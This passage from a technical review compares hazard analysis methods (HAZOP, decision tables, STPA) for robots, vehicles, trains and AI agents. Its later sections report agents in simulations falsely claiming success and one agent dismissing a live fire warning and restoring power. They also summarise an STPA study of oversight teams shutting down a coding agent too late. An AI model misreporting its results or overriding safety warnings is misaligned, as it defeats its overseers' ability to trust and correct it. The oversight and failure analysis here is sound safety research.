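Dogramadzi and colleagues criticise earlier analyses of service robots, including one of the walking frame, for leaving out such encounters. Guiochet's later list partly addresses this criticism by including collisions with people other than the patient and cases where the robot gets in the way of medical staff. But an analyst who works from diagrams of the task can still overlook a dog or a flight of stairs.

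Their alternative, Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, starts with the place where the robot will work. Analysts use a separate set of guidewords to look for things the robot might meet there, whether or not they are part of its job. For the waiter, they could walk through the restaurant at different times of day and ask what the robot's model would contain at each spot. On finding a wet floor after closing time, they might notice that the model has no entry for how slippery a floor is. They could then add that entry to the worksheet and apply the ordinary guidewords to it.

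The laboratory tested the method in several small trials in 2011 and 2012, which give limited evidence of how well it would work in a restaurant or on a busy street. Dogramadzi and colleagues also accept that no analysis can guarantee a complete list of hazards. Guidewords can cover the general types of hazard, but identifying specific cases still depends on the analysts' knowledge and intuition.

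Of these methods, a survey is still the most direct remedy for missing context, because it does not start from the designers' own list. A team could do the survey first, add the missing parameters to the worksheet, and then begin the study of the internal model.

### Overlapping words and growing worksheets

The same deviation often fits several guidewords. If a radar should report a distance every 0.1 seconds and one report arrives 0.15 seconds late, the team could classify the deviation as "late", as an omission in the interval when the report was due, or as a commission in the next interval. Pumfrey recommends treating an event as late only if it still falls within the right interval. For a record with a missing item, he accepts either "omission" or "value", as long as the team makes the same choice every time.

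Molloy and McDermid see overlap among "no", "more", "less", "as well as" and "part of", and suggest that experience might reduce all five to false positives and false negatives. This would shorten the worksheet but leave out the case of the half-detected bus. It would also leave out counting errors, which they think "more" and "less" may still help to find. Guiochet is less concerned about the overlap, because it does not matter which word leads to a hazard as long as one does. In the MIRAS study, a fall caused by the robot came up 98 times.

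Repeated entries matter more when a team counts them, because the count partly reflects how many guidewords and diagrams lead to a hazard. A hazard with 98 entries is not necessarily more likely than one with a single entry.

Every addition multiplies the work. A cruise control with 6 parameters, 10 guidewords, 5 scenarios and 2 operating modes produces 600 combinations. Adding "outdated" and four relations raises this to

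(6 + 4) × 11 × 5 × 2 = 1,100

The modes are worth including because, as Molloy and McDermid point out, an error in the relative speed of the vehicle ahead has different effects when the car is moving off from a standstill than when it is holding its speed.

The time each combination takes varies widely. In Pumfrey's largest study, two researchers spent about 300 hours on a computer-assisted braking system and analysed 73 deviations in nine data flows, or about four hours per deviation. The SAPHARI analyst covered 2,520 deviations in half a month, or roughly 80 working hours, which is less than two minutes per deviation. But the braking study included redesigning the system, and the researchers had to do much of the analysis at least twice as the design changed. Most of the SAPHARI deviations yielded nothing and needed only a brief look.

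The researchers in the braking study repeated some work unnecessarily because they had carried on as if their own suggested changes were already in the design, so the worksheet matched no version of it. Pumfrey therefore advises analysts to work from one fixed version and record every change as a recommendation, however obvious it seems. He also found that a full team is worthwhile only for the overall design. Pairs did well on the details, while one person alone tended to run out of ideas.

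His most useful advice for a large worksheet is to work backwards from the outputs. If a wrong output cannot hurt anyone, the data that feed only that output need little attention. For the cruise control, a team would start with the commands to brake and accelerate and list the model entries each command uses. It could then leave out an entry that only changes the colour of a dashboard symbol, unless the driver relies on that symbol to know whether the cruise control is on.

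Companies could also share some of the work. Molloy and McDermid compare cars with airliners, whose makers keep lists of known hazards for standard functions and extend them for new designs. The Airbus A380, for instance, has steerable wheels on its main landing gear, so its makers had to consider a landing with those wheels pointing the wrong way. A common worksheet for cruise control would give each car maker a starting point, and its team could concentrate on what is different about its own sensors, software and the roads where its cars will drive.

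## Tracing wrong beliefs to unsafe actions

In a HAZOP, analysts take an item in the internal model and look for ways it could be wrong. They can also start with the actions a machine can choose and work back to the beliefs that would lead it to choose a dangerous one. Hawkins and colleagues include such a method, called decision analysis, in their guidance. STPA also starts from decisions, but it covers people and ordinary control computers as well as autonomous systems.

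### Truth, belief and choice in one table

Hawkins and colleagues begin by breaking a task into steps. At some steps the system needs a fact, which the analysts write as a yes-or-no question, such as "Is an obstacle present in the planned path?" At others the system must choose, and the analysts list its options. For each choice, they combine the true answer, the answer in the system's model and each option, then judge the outcome.

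Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a robot moving through a building, where there may be an object in its path. The robot can continue at the same speed, slow down, change path, or stop and wait. With two true states, two beliefs and four options, the full table has 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 rows. Hawkins and colleagues give outcomes for the first nine rows below. The other seven outcomes and the last column extend their reasoning.

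| Row | Object in path? | Robot believes there is one? | Option | Outcome | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Continue | Collision | Decision |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Slow down | Less severe collision | Decision |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Change path | Safe | None |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction | Decision, if another path was free |
| 5 | Yes | No | Continue | Collision | Model |
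| 6 | Yes | No | Slow down | Less severe collision | Model |
| 7 | Yes | No | Change path | Not possible | None |
| 8 | Yes | No | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction | Both |
| 9 | No | No | Continue | Safe | None |
| 10 | No | No | Slow down | Safe but slow | Decision |
| 11 | No | No | Change path | Not possible | None |
| 12 | No | No | Stop and wait | Needless stop, possible obstruction | Decision |
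| 13 | No | Yes | Continue | Safe by luck | Both |
| 14 | No | Yes | Slow down | Safe by luck | Both |
| 15 | No | Yes | Change path | Needless detour | Model |
| 16 | No | Yes | Stop and wait | Needless stop, possible obstruction | Model |

The robot hits the object in both row 1 and row 5. In row 1 it detects the object but drives on anyway, so the designers need to change the decision rule, and a better sensor would not help. In row 5 its choice is sensible given its belief that the path is clear, so the designers need to improve its sensing or understanding. The insulin pump in Hawkins and colleagues' medical example fails in the same way as the robot in row 1, because its model includes a rise in the patient's blood sugar but it leaves the dose unchanged.

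In row 13, the robot wrongly believes that an object is in its way and drives on anyway. The decision rule uses only this belief, so the robot would also drive on in row 1, where the object is real, and hit it. A test in an empty corridor that counted only collisions would miss this fault.

Once the designers have chosen a decision rule, they can rule out most rows. A robot that changes path when it believes there is an object, and otherwise continues, can reach only rows 3, 5, 9 and 15. Among these, a collision happens only when the robot fails to detect an object. Early in a project, the team may not have a rule yet, and it needs all 16 rows to write one.

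Rows 12 and 16 describe needless stops, which can also hurt people. In another of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a car about to enter a roundabout stops for a cyclist who is not there, and the car behind runs into it. At 8 metres per second, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs a gap of at least 12 metres, even if both cars brake equally hard. Hitting a real cyclist would usually be worse, so the designers may accept some needless stops. But they can weigh the two dangers only if both are in the table.

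Hawkins and colleagues mark row 7 as impossible because a robot that believes its path is clear has no reason to steer around anything. In an earlier version of the method, *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) classes a similar case, taking another route without knowing about a danger, as safe but "predicated on erroneous understanding". This label is more useful than "impossible" if the robot can change route for other reasons, such as a busy lift, because it records that the robot avoided the danger by chance.

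Osborne and colleagues developed the method on small robots that deliver packages in a three-storey university building. Their published table covers a robot approaching a blind corner that it may not know about. One requirement is that the robot slow to 0.25 metres per second near a blind corner, which works only if the robot knows the corner is there. Another is that the building's management system enforce lower speeds at such corners, which protects people even when the robot's belief is false.

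The building system cannot detect a corner that somebody creates by leaving a bag against a desk. For such corners, Osborne and colleagues suggest that the robot use a depth camera to compare how far it can see with how far it can normally see from the same spot. That remedy relies on an accurate map of the building, so it could fail if the map is out of date.

### Pruning the table

With n yes-or-no facts and k options, the table has

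2ⁿ × 2ⁿ × k = 4ⁿ × k

rows. Suppose that the robot's decision depends on whether an object is in its path, whether the floor is wet, and whether a person is walking close behind. There are 8 true states and 8 possible sets of beliefs, which make 64 pairs. With four options, the table has 256 rows. Two more facts would bring it to 4,096.

Teams can keep the number down by including only facts that bear on the decision. For a shuttle entering a roundabout, Osborne and colleagues would include a cyclist on the roundabout but leave out a pedestrian on the footpath 20 metres behind.

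They can also judge the outcomes before adding the beliefs. The physical outcome depends only on the true state and the option, which leaves 8 × 4 = 32 cases, and many of these merge because one or two of the facts make no difference. If obstruction is left aside, ten lines are enough:

| Option | True state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Object | Collision |
| Continue | No object | Safe |
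| Slow down | Object | Less severe collision |
| Slow down | No object | Safe |
| Change path | Wet floor | Possible skid |
| Change path | Dry floor | Safe |
| Stop and wait | Person close behind | Person may walk into the robot |
| Stop and wait | Nobody behind, object, wet floor | Robot may slide into the object |
| Stop and wait | Nobody behind, object, dry floor | Safe |
| Stop and wait | Nobody behind, no object | Safe but needless |

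The team needs to consider beliefs only for the five hazardous lines. For each one, it can ask which false beliefs would lead a robot to choose that option, and whether a robot with a correct model might still choose it. For example, a robot might stop in front of somebody because it has not detected the person, or because its rule ignores people behind it.

The short table also shows that every choice is hazardous when there is an object ahead, the floor is wet and somebody is close behind. Better perception at that moment cannot help, so the requirement has to apply earlier, for instance by making the robot drive slowly on any wet floor.

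Another shortcut is to allow only one false belief at a time. With three facts, this leaves each true state with one correct set of beliefs and three incorrect ones, so the table shrinks from 256 rows to 8 × 4 × 4 = 128. However, this omits cases where one cause produces two false beliefs. For example, a dirty lens could hide both the object and the wet floor.

Osborne and colleagues prune later. They use the table to find the hazardous outcomes, mark the questions in the task diagram that could lead to them, and apply HAZOP guidewords only to those questions. A full HAZOP of the same delivery task had 834 lines. They drop safe outcomes from this study, but a team should first check that an outcome was not safe merely by luck, as in row 13.

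Pruning can also remove too much without anybody noticing. The heading of the blind-corner table lists both a blind corner and an object in the robot's path, but the columns for truth and belief vary only the corner. Varying both would give 64 rows instead of the 14 that Osborne and colleagues list. Their table treats driving on as correct when there is no blind corner, which is true only if the robot can deal with the object separately.

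A decision table describes a single moment, so it leaves out error sequences like those in STEAM. In an example from *The missing link* (2021), a car turns left across traffic after its software misses an oncoming vehicle in several camera frames in a row. The table can contain only the resulting belief, "no vehicle coming".

Osborne and colleagues accept that the method, like a HAZOP, can miss dangers that depend on a fact nobody has listed. They had applied it to only one robot system, in a building they could largely control, and did not claim that it would work as well elsewhere.

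### The four steps of STPA

The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses an aircraft's automatic brakes as an example. The pilots arm the system before landing, and a computer applies the brakes after touchdown.

Analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or damage to the aircraft. They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to those losses in the worst conditions. One hazard is that the aircraft slows too little after landing. "Brake failure" does not belong on this list because it is a cause, and including it could distract the team from cases in which the brakes work. The analysts then reverse each hazard to get a constraint, such as that the aircraft must slow sufficiently after landing.

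The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. The pilots can arm the brake computer or switch it off, and the computer commands the brakes. Information about wheel speed and faults flows back up. A command arrow means only that the command can be given, since a pilot may disobey air traffic control and a valve may not open.

The analysts then take each command and look for situations in which it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas describe four types of unsafe control action:

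| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that is needed | The armed computer does not brake after landing |
| The controller gives a command that causes a hazard | The computer brakes during a normal take-off |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The computer starts braking too long after touchdown |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The computer releases the brakes while the aircraft is still moving fast |

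Braking too weakly, or harder on one side than on the other, counts as giving a hazardous command. Leveson and Thomas state that the four types are provably complete. Their claim covers the ways a command can be unsafe, but analysts still have to identify the situations in which it is unsafe.

An STPA entry has to describe the true situation. Leveson and Thomas accept "the computer brakes during a normal take-off" but reject "the computer brakes when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing". The belief is only one possible cause, and a team that wrote it into the entry might overlook a programming error with the same effect. Hawkins and colleagues also leave beliefs out of their hazardous scenarios.

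In the last step, the analysts look for causes. A controller may have broken down, followed a bad rule, obeyed an unsafe command from another controller, or acted on a flawed internal model. Information can leave a controller with a flawed model by four routes:

| Route | Example for the brake computer | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| The information is wrong | A faulty sensor reports that the wheels are not turning | Inconsistency if another belief contradicts it; otherwise missing context |
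| The information is right, but the controller misinterprets or ignores it | Wheel speed drops briefly to zero as the anti-skid system works, and the computer concludes that the aircraft has stopped | Inconsistency if the model also has a high ground speed; otherwise missing context |
| The information arrives late or not at all | A filter delays the wheel-speed signal, so the model still has the aircraft in the air | Stale model |
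| The design does not provide the information | The computer has no measure of water on the runway | Missing context |

Leveson and Thomas consider a computer that fails to brake because its model shows the aircraft in the air. They list several possible explanations: the wheels may be sliding on water, a crosswind may have produced conflicting signals, or a sensor may have failed. Only the sensor failure involves a broken part. The list closely resembles the events at Warsaw, which happened 25 years before the handbook appeared.

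Leveson and Thomas do not treat model mismatches as a separate route to unsafe actions. Instead, they tell analysts to consider each controller's beliefs about the other controllers and about past states, as well as its predictions. Their method also covers failures after the decision. For example, the computer may give the right command, but the brakes may still not work because of a wiring error. A table of beliefs and options would not include this case.

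### Thomas's formal contexts

The instruction to find every unsafe situation leaves much to the analysts' imagination. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, makes the search more systematic by writing each hazardous control action as

(S, T, CA, C)

where S is the controller, T is whether it provides the command, CA is the command and C is the context. A context is a set of variables with their values, such as "train motion: stopped".

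His example is a computer that opens a train's doors. The hazards are that the doors close on somebody, that they open while the train is moving or away from a platform, and that people cannot get out in an emergency. These hazards supply the variables. For the command to open the doors, the variables are whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, and whether the train is at a platform. They give eight contexts, which Thomas merges into four rows:

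| Train | Emergency? | At a platform? | Is opening the doors hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | Yes |
| Stopped | Yes | Doesn't matter | No |
| Stopped | No | No | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Yes | No |

Analysts make a similar table for not opening the doors and separately check whether a command could be hazardous if given early or late. For example, when the train is stopped in an emergency, opening the doors late is dangerous even though opening them is the right action.

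A computer can generate every combination, leaving the engineers to remove the harmless ones. Thomas notes that the engineers then have nothing to add, because the full list must contain every hazardous case. However, the list is complete only for the variables and values used to generate it. If nobody has considered that a train might stop beside a live electric rail, every row about an emergency exit will leave out the rail.

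A team can also use the variables to check for missing context. Thomas requires the controller's model to include every variable on which a hazard depends, so any variable that appears in the team's hazardous rows but not in the machine's model is a gap.

Let HP(c) mean that providing the command in context c causes a hazard, and HNP(c) that not providing it does. If R(c) means that the rules require the command in context c, then safe rules must satisfy

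HP(c) ⇒ not R(c)

HNP(c) ⇒ R(c)

If HP and HNP are both true in the same context, no rule can satisfy both conditions, and software can flag the conflict for the engineers. A fire on a moving train might be such a case, because people could fall out if the doors open and be trapped if they stay shut. Thomas proposes changing the train so that passengers can escape into the next carriage.

These conditions use the true context, c, but the door computer has only the context in its model, b, so it opens the doors when R(b) is true. Safe rules prevent hazardous commands when b equals c, but not always when b differs from c. HP(c) and R(b) can then both be true, so the doors open when they should stay shut. HNP(c) can also be true while R(b) is false, so the doors stay shut when people need to get out.

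Thomas does not list the dangerous false beliefs, but his tables make it possible to count them. Suppose the computer opens the doors when the train has stopped and either is at a platform or has an emergency on board, and that nobody is standing in the doorway. Each of the eight contexts allows three single mistakes, or 24 in all, of which eight cause a hazard:

| False belief about | Contexts in which it causes a hazard | Example |
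|---|---|---|
| Motion | 5 of 8 | The doors open as the train passes a platform |
| Emergency | 2 of 8 | The doors stay shut on a burning train stopped in a tunnel |
| Position | 1 of 8 | The doors open when the train has stopped short of the platform |

By this count, the belief about motion most needs a second source. But the count leaves out how often each context occurs. Trains stop short of platforms far more often than they catch fire, so the team would have to add frequencies before deciding where to spend money.

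### The dispute over HAZOP

Leveson has long argued that older methods are inadequate for software. She restated the case for the chemical industry, where HAZOP began, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). She calls HAZOP very powerful and credits it with looking at deviations as well as failures, but argues that its assumptions about what causes accidents are no longer complete. Software usually does exactly what its developers intended, and the accident happens because the intention was wrong. Operators now supervise automation more than they work valves, and they make mistakes because they are confused about the state of the plant.

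Her main example is an explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands in 2014. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene after replacing its catalyst pellets. Both the operators and the designers believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the pellets. Tests had once shown this, but the composition of the pellets had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene reacted with the pellets, and the pressure rose. As designed, an automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, but this trapped the gas. The operators' instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising, so they thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat.

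The belief about the pellets was a stale model that everybody shared. A HAZOP team with the same belief could have considered "more temperature" without foreseeing a runaway reaction. STPA would have prompted analysts to ask what information kept the belief up to date, but only if they had thought to list that belief. Leveson analyzed the explosion after investigators already knew which belief mattered, so the case is stronger evidence of a gap in HAZOP than of STPA's ability to fill it. She acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons of the two methods exist.

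Molloy and McDermid at York had already given reasons to keep HAZOP for perception. They point out that engineers commonly model computer systems as flows of data, which suits HAZOP, and perception fits this description well. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) likewise uses SHARD for a medical robot.

Molloy and McDermid's version also avoids part of Leveson's objection. Their analysts compare the model with ground truth, so missing a pedestrian is a deviation even if the software works exactly as its developers intended. The objection applies more strongly to a HAZOP of the decision rules, where a rule can match the design intent and still be dangerous.

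Monkhouse, also at York, criticises STPA based on her experience with cars. Analysts usually put the driver at the top of the control diagram and the automation below. This suits a driver who hands over control and later takes it back, but it is artificial when driver and car steer together continuously. She also warns that the diagrams take time and knowledge to build and can become unwieldy, as with one for a lane-centring system that had 26 elements.

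Monkhouse's criticism applies more to how analysts use STPA than to the method itself. Leveson and Thomas allow two controllers to act on the same process with neither above the other, and they warn that each may make wrong assumptions about what the other will do. Monkhouse builds her own method on STPA, combined with her model of shared control. York's guidance also includes Baumgart and Punnekkat's STPA of a quarry handover.

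A team can also combine the two approaches. It can use STPA or a decision table to identify which false beliefs would lead to a dangerous command, then use a HAZOP of the perception software to look for ways those beliefs might arise. For the train, the team might spend most of its HAZOP on the signals the door computer uses to determine whether the train is moving. Osborne and colleagues already work in this order when they apply guidewords only to the questions behind a hazardous decision.

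### STPA for AI agents

Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to AI agents, as Barrett and colleagues did in their study of supervisors' mistaken beliefs. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied an agent that writes software inside the company that developed it. They used public documents to describe a typical company.

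Their control diagram has an oversight team at the top, then a software engineer, then the agent, with the company's code as the controlled process. One hazard is that the safeguards do not match what the agent can do. One unsafe control action is that the oversight team shuts the agent down too late, after it has produced something harmful.

Carlucci and colleagues describe two ways the delay can occur without any part being broken. The team may recognise the problem but have to wait for an internal procedure, or a warning may sit in a queue, leaving the team with a stale model of what the agent is doing. If warnings take 30 minutes to arrive and the agent makes one change a minute, it will have made 30 changes before anyone on the team learns of the first. The two causes need different remedies, since a faster monitor does not shorten an internal procedure.

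They decided against HAZOP because it assumes clearly defined parts with a clear design intent and does not allow for an opponent who adapts. The assumption about parts is reasonable for a camera and its detection software, but much less so for an agent that can tackle almost any programming task.

STPA still relies heavily on judgement. Carlucci and colleagues expect other analysts with the same documents to draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They used one language model to suggest causes and another to group them, and they advise readers to treat the results as candidates rather than a complete list. Without a company's internal records, they could not check whether any of the scenarios occurs in practice. A company could test the late-shutdown scenario by measuring how long the team takes to respond to each warning and how much an agent can change in that time.

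## How well the categories and methods work

A classification of failures helps a hazard study only if it fits the failures that occur and different analysts apply it in much the same way. Four collections of failures, from a robot, hospitals and AI agents, use their own labels but describe enough cases to try out the four categories (missing context, stale model, inconsistency and model mismatch). Evidence on the methods comes mainly from small comparisons in which researchers gave two or more teams the same system to analyse.

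### Dive reports from an underwater robot

Sentry is an autonomous underwater vehicle that the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in the United States uses to explore the deep sea. After each dive, its operators write a short account of what they planned and what happened. *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (Thierauf and Scheutz, 2026) analysed the reports of 445 dives. On 253 of them, everything went to plan. The other 192 (43%) included some kind of failure, meaning a departure from the plan. Sentry still completed its mission on 168 of these, while the remaining 24, about 5% of all dives, ended early and counted as failed missions.

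Thierauf and Scheutz sorted the causes into hardware, software, the environment and human error, and no category accounted for a majority. A wrong internal model can arise in any of them. In one software failure, duplicate copies of a program kept data from important sensors out of the navigation system. In one human error, the survey points in the plan were not the places the scientists wanted to study. The totals for each category therefore do not show how many dives involved a wrong internal model.

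The reports also make it hard to work out why something failed. Suppose a sensor always stops partway through a dive. Sentry is deep under water by then, so pressure looks like the cause, but somebody may have set the sensor to switch off after a fixed time. Thierauf and Scheutz conclude that tracing a cause generally requires access to the software while running, which a written report cannot provide.

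### Critical incidents in anaesthesia

The table of Endsley's error types comes from *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016), which also measured how often those errors occurred in 200 reports from an anonymous German reporting system. Two experts independently identified the critical action in each report. They then decided whether a faulty picture of the situation had led to it and, if so, whether the error lay in perception, comprehension or projection.

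Such an error appeared in 163 reports, or 81.5%. Of these, 76 involved errors of perception, 63 of comprehension and 24 of projection. In one case, a pump programmed for the anaesthetic propofol was delivering the painkiller remifentanil, and the pump's display gave the drug's name only in small type.

The experts agreed in 90% of cases on whether there was an error at all. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most of the reports contained one. Two people who each answered "yes" at random 80% of the time would agree in 68% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

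κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The experts agreed on whether a belief was wrong in 90% of cases. Chance alone would produce 68% agreement, so κ was 0.69. They agreed on the level of the error in only 67% of cases, with a κ of 0.48. They could therefore recognise a wrong belief fairly reliably, but they often disagreed about how it had arisen.

Schulz and colleagues attribute this partly to the reports, which were seldom detailed enough. If a patient had no arterial line to measure blood pressure continuously, the doctor lacked data, which is an error of perception. But the doctor may have decided against the line after misunderstanding the patient's condition, which is an error of comprehension.

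The coding rules also affected the totals. When related errors occurred at several levels, the experts recorded only the most basic one, which favours perception. Similarly, the rule for choosing a main category among the four favours inconsistencies and mismatches because an analyst checks for them first. A different order would give different totals for the same incidents.

An earlier study of 143 aviation incidents found that 76% of errors were in perception and only 3% in projection. Schulz and colleagues suggest that pilots always have the same instruments, whereas anaesthetists have to decide what to measure. Both studies used voluntary reports, so neither shows how common these errors are across all flights or operations. The experts also knew how each incident had turned out, which makes a false belief easier to spot.

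### AI agents in simulations

In a simulation, researchers know the ground truth and can record every action. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models as copilots during emergencies in two types of simulated light aircraft. Each model could read instruments and set switches but had to recall the emergency procedure. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, achieved every goal without breaking a safety rule in 72.6% of its runs.

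Yuan and colleagues then reviewed all 557 failed runs by four models that display their reasoning as text. They used six labels, and a run could have more than one. The most common label was inconsistent execution, which appeared in 54.4% of failed runs. It usually meant that the model skipped, without explanation, a step it had carried out in another run of the same kind of emergency. In 39.1%, the model gave a reason for an action that went against the aircraft's handbook. "Misreading the observed state" was less common than either.

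In one run, an agent dealing with an electrical fire left the standby battery connected, so the fire kept burning. Five further checks all showed the fire warning. The agent wrote that the warning "might just stay lit until we reset things", opened the cabin vents and switched the power back on.

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on more ordinary tasks, such as changing a password in a simulated app. They ran each task with and without added difficulties. One difficulty is a request from an acquaintance of the user for a change that the user has not approved. Another is an error message that does not reveal whether the app saved the agent's change. With all the difficulties present, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%.

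Agents claimed a success they had not achieved, or an action they had not taken, in 27.4% of runs in the easier setting and 61.4% in the harder one. Most of this rise occurred because agents failed more often. The share of failed runs that ended in a claim of success rose only from 81% to 88%.

### Sorting the failures

Most of these cases fit one of the four categories, but often only on a condition that the published record does not settle:

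| Failure | Category | What an analyst would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| A methane sensor on the outside of Sentry adds drag on one side, and the vehicle wanders off its track | Missing context, if the model leaves out the extra drag | What the control software assumed about drag |
| Sentry surveys the wrong points | Model mismatch between vehicle and scientists | Nothing more |
| A pump programmed for propofol delivers remifentanil | Model mismatch if a nurse knew which drug was in the syringe; otherwise missing context | What the nurse believed |
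| An agent dismisses a live fire warning | Missing context, loosely | Nothing more, if its written reasoning is accurate |
| An agent leaves out a step that it usually carries out | Possibly none | Whether it believed it had done the step |
| An agent reports success after failing | Model mismatch or missing context | Whether it had registered the failure |
| A thruster breaks, and Sentry detects this and ends the dive | None | Nothing more |

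The fire warning is hard to classify. The agent's model contained both "the warning is lit" and "the fire is out", but the agent had reconciled these apparently inconsistent beliefs by assuming that the warning was left over from earlier. This is the reverse of a stale model, because the agent treated a current reading as an old one, so an expiry time would not have helped. A suitable derived safety requirement would be "The agent shall not restore power while the fire warning is lit", which applies whatever the agent believes about the warning.

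The omitted steps may fall outside the categories. A model that performs a step in one run and skips it in the next may have a correct picture of the aircraft both times, or it may have wrongly believed that it had already done the step. The four models' failed runs contained 1,580 unmet goals and broken safety rules, and in 990 of these (63%) the text contained no reason for what the model did. A hazard study that looked only for wrong beliefs could easily miss skipped steps, so it also needs to check that the agent has completed every step.

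Internal records are most necessary for classifying false claims of success. If the agent had registered the failure and still reported success, its model was right and the user's was wrong, so the failure is classified as a mismatch. If the agent believed its own report, both had the same false belief, and the failure is classified as missing context. Lia and Dipta's grading program compares the final state of the apps with the agent's actions and messages, which can show that a claim is false but not which explanation is correct. In practice, an independent check of the result would catch both kinds of failure.

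The ambiguous error message is easier to analyse because it leaves the agent with the same internal model whether or not the app saved the change. If the app did save it, sending it again may duplicate it. If it did not, giving up leaves the task undone. Unlike the car that cannot tell ice from dry tarmac, the agent has an action that is safe in both situations: checking whether the change was saved before trying again. When this was the only added difficulty, the agents still mishandled it in about half of their runs. In 41% of those runs the change took effect twice, and in 51% the app refused the repeated request.

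### HAZOP and STPA on the same system

The STPA Handbook claims that whenever researchers have compared STPA with older methods, including HAZOP, it has found every cause they found and many more. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) points out that the handbook gives no direct references for this claim.

A comparison at the Finnish research centre VTT covered a planned fleet of driverless carriers that would move containers around a port on the same roads as trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers used STPA and two others used HAZOP, with the same system description and about the same amount of time. The two groups found mostly similar scenarios. Both methods worked well for commands that come late or in the wrong order, because HAZOP's guidewords closely resemble STPA's four types of unsafe control action.

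STPA helped more than HAZOP with carriers that behave as designed but are still dangerous in some conditions, and with checking whether a machine has carried out a command. But it also required more knowledge of the method, and its long written entries sometimes hindered group work. HAZOP allows a team to add guidewords for autonomy, but this team did not come up with any.

Heikkilä and colleagues compared the methods by the participants' experience of using them and did not count hazards. Each method had only one small team, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the people. The teams also exchanged some ideas at the start, which may have made their results more alike. The study does not support the handbook's claim of a large advantage, but it is too small to refute it. The carriers were only a concept, so there were no accidents to check either analysis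 against.

For *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues held three one-day workshops in Australia in 2021, each with eight or nine people from the mining industry. The participants tried STPA, a loosely structured hazard discussion (HAZID), an analysis of equipment failures (FMECA) and a method that examines how people make decisions (SAfER). All four produced similar information. On a five-point scale, the participants' average ratings for effectiveness ranged only from 3.70 for FMECA to 3.96 for SAfER, with STPA at 3.83. They rated STPA the hardest to learn.

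These ratings are first impressions, since participants had about 75 minutes for each method. STPA always came last, so participants could reuse hazards they had already thought of. Hassall and colleagues recommend combining parts of several methods but did not test a combination.

STPA does better in comparisons with methods other than HAZOP. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 students analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements than fault trees or failure modes and effects analysis, but it took these beginners longer. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA over Functional Hazard Analysis. Neither result shows that STPA would outperform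 HAZOP, which already covers more than component failures.

Counting hazards is also a weak way to compare methods, because a method that examines more control actions will tend to list more hazards. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that its extended method, DeepSTPA, finds more hazards than ordinary STPA but takes longer. The paper calls this unsurprising, because DeepSTPA also covers how developers build the learned software and so has more control actions to examine. With four types of unsafe control action, a diagram with 10 control actions gives 40 prompts, and one with 25 gives 100. The extra prompts may reveal important new hazards, but a higher count alone is not evidence that they do.

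### Do two teams find the same hazards?

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports an unusual test in which independent safety auditors compared the hazard logs of two companies competing for a British defence contract. The companies had designed equipment for a land vehicle over the same period and to the same requirements. Both had used HAZOP, checklists and past experience to identify hazards.

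By the end, one company had 40 hazards and the other 41, with 35 in common. To estimate how many both had missed, Caseley and colleagues borrowed a method that biologists use to count animals. The biologists tag some animals, release them, and see what proportion of a second catch has tags. Here, one company's hazards are the tagged animals and the other's are the second catch:

total ≈ (40 × 41) / 35 ≈ 47

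The two logs together contained 46 hazards, and only an estimated one hazard was missing from both. Each company alone had found 85% to 88% of the estimated total. Halfway through the project, the logs had 45 and 33 hazards but only 22 in common. The estimated total was then about 68, and one company had found about two thirds of these hazards while the other company had found about half.

The estimate assumes that the companies worked independently and that all hazards were equally easy to find. Suppose both companies had overlooked the same kind of fact and so could not have found 20 more hazards. Their logs would be the same and the estimate would still be 47, but the true total would be at least 66. The method is therefore weakest for missing context, where analysts most need to know what they have overlooked.

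The auditors also had to decide which entries matched. One company had separate entries for stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate manuals, while the other had the single entry "human error". The companies gave the same severity to only 23 of the 35 matching hazards. For two hazards, one company's rating was negligible and the other's was catastrophic. Some of these differences were reasonable, because one design used more toxic materials than the other.

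Individual analysts are less consistent. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, tested STPA and two other methods that examine whole systems. They measured whether analysts reached the same results when repeating an analysis, and how well those results matched a reference. Analysts identified the most risks with STPA, but scores on both measures were weak to moderate for all three methods, with no significant difference between them.

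*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* found weak to moderate agreement among 30 expert accident investigators using three methods. Agreement was significantly higher with CAST, which uses the same theory of accidents as STPA, than with the other two.

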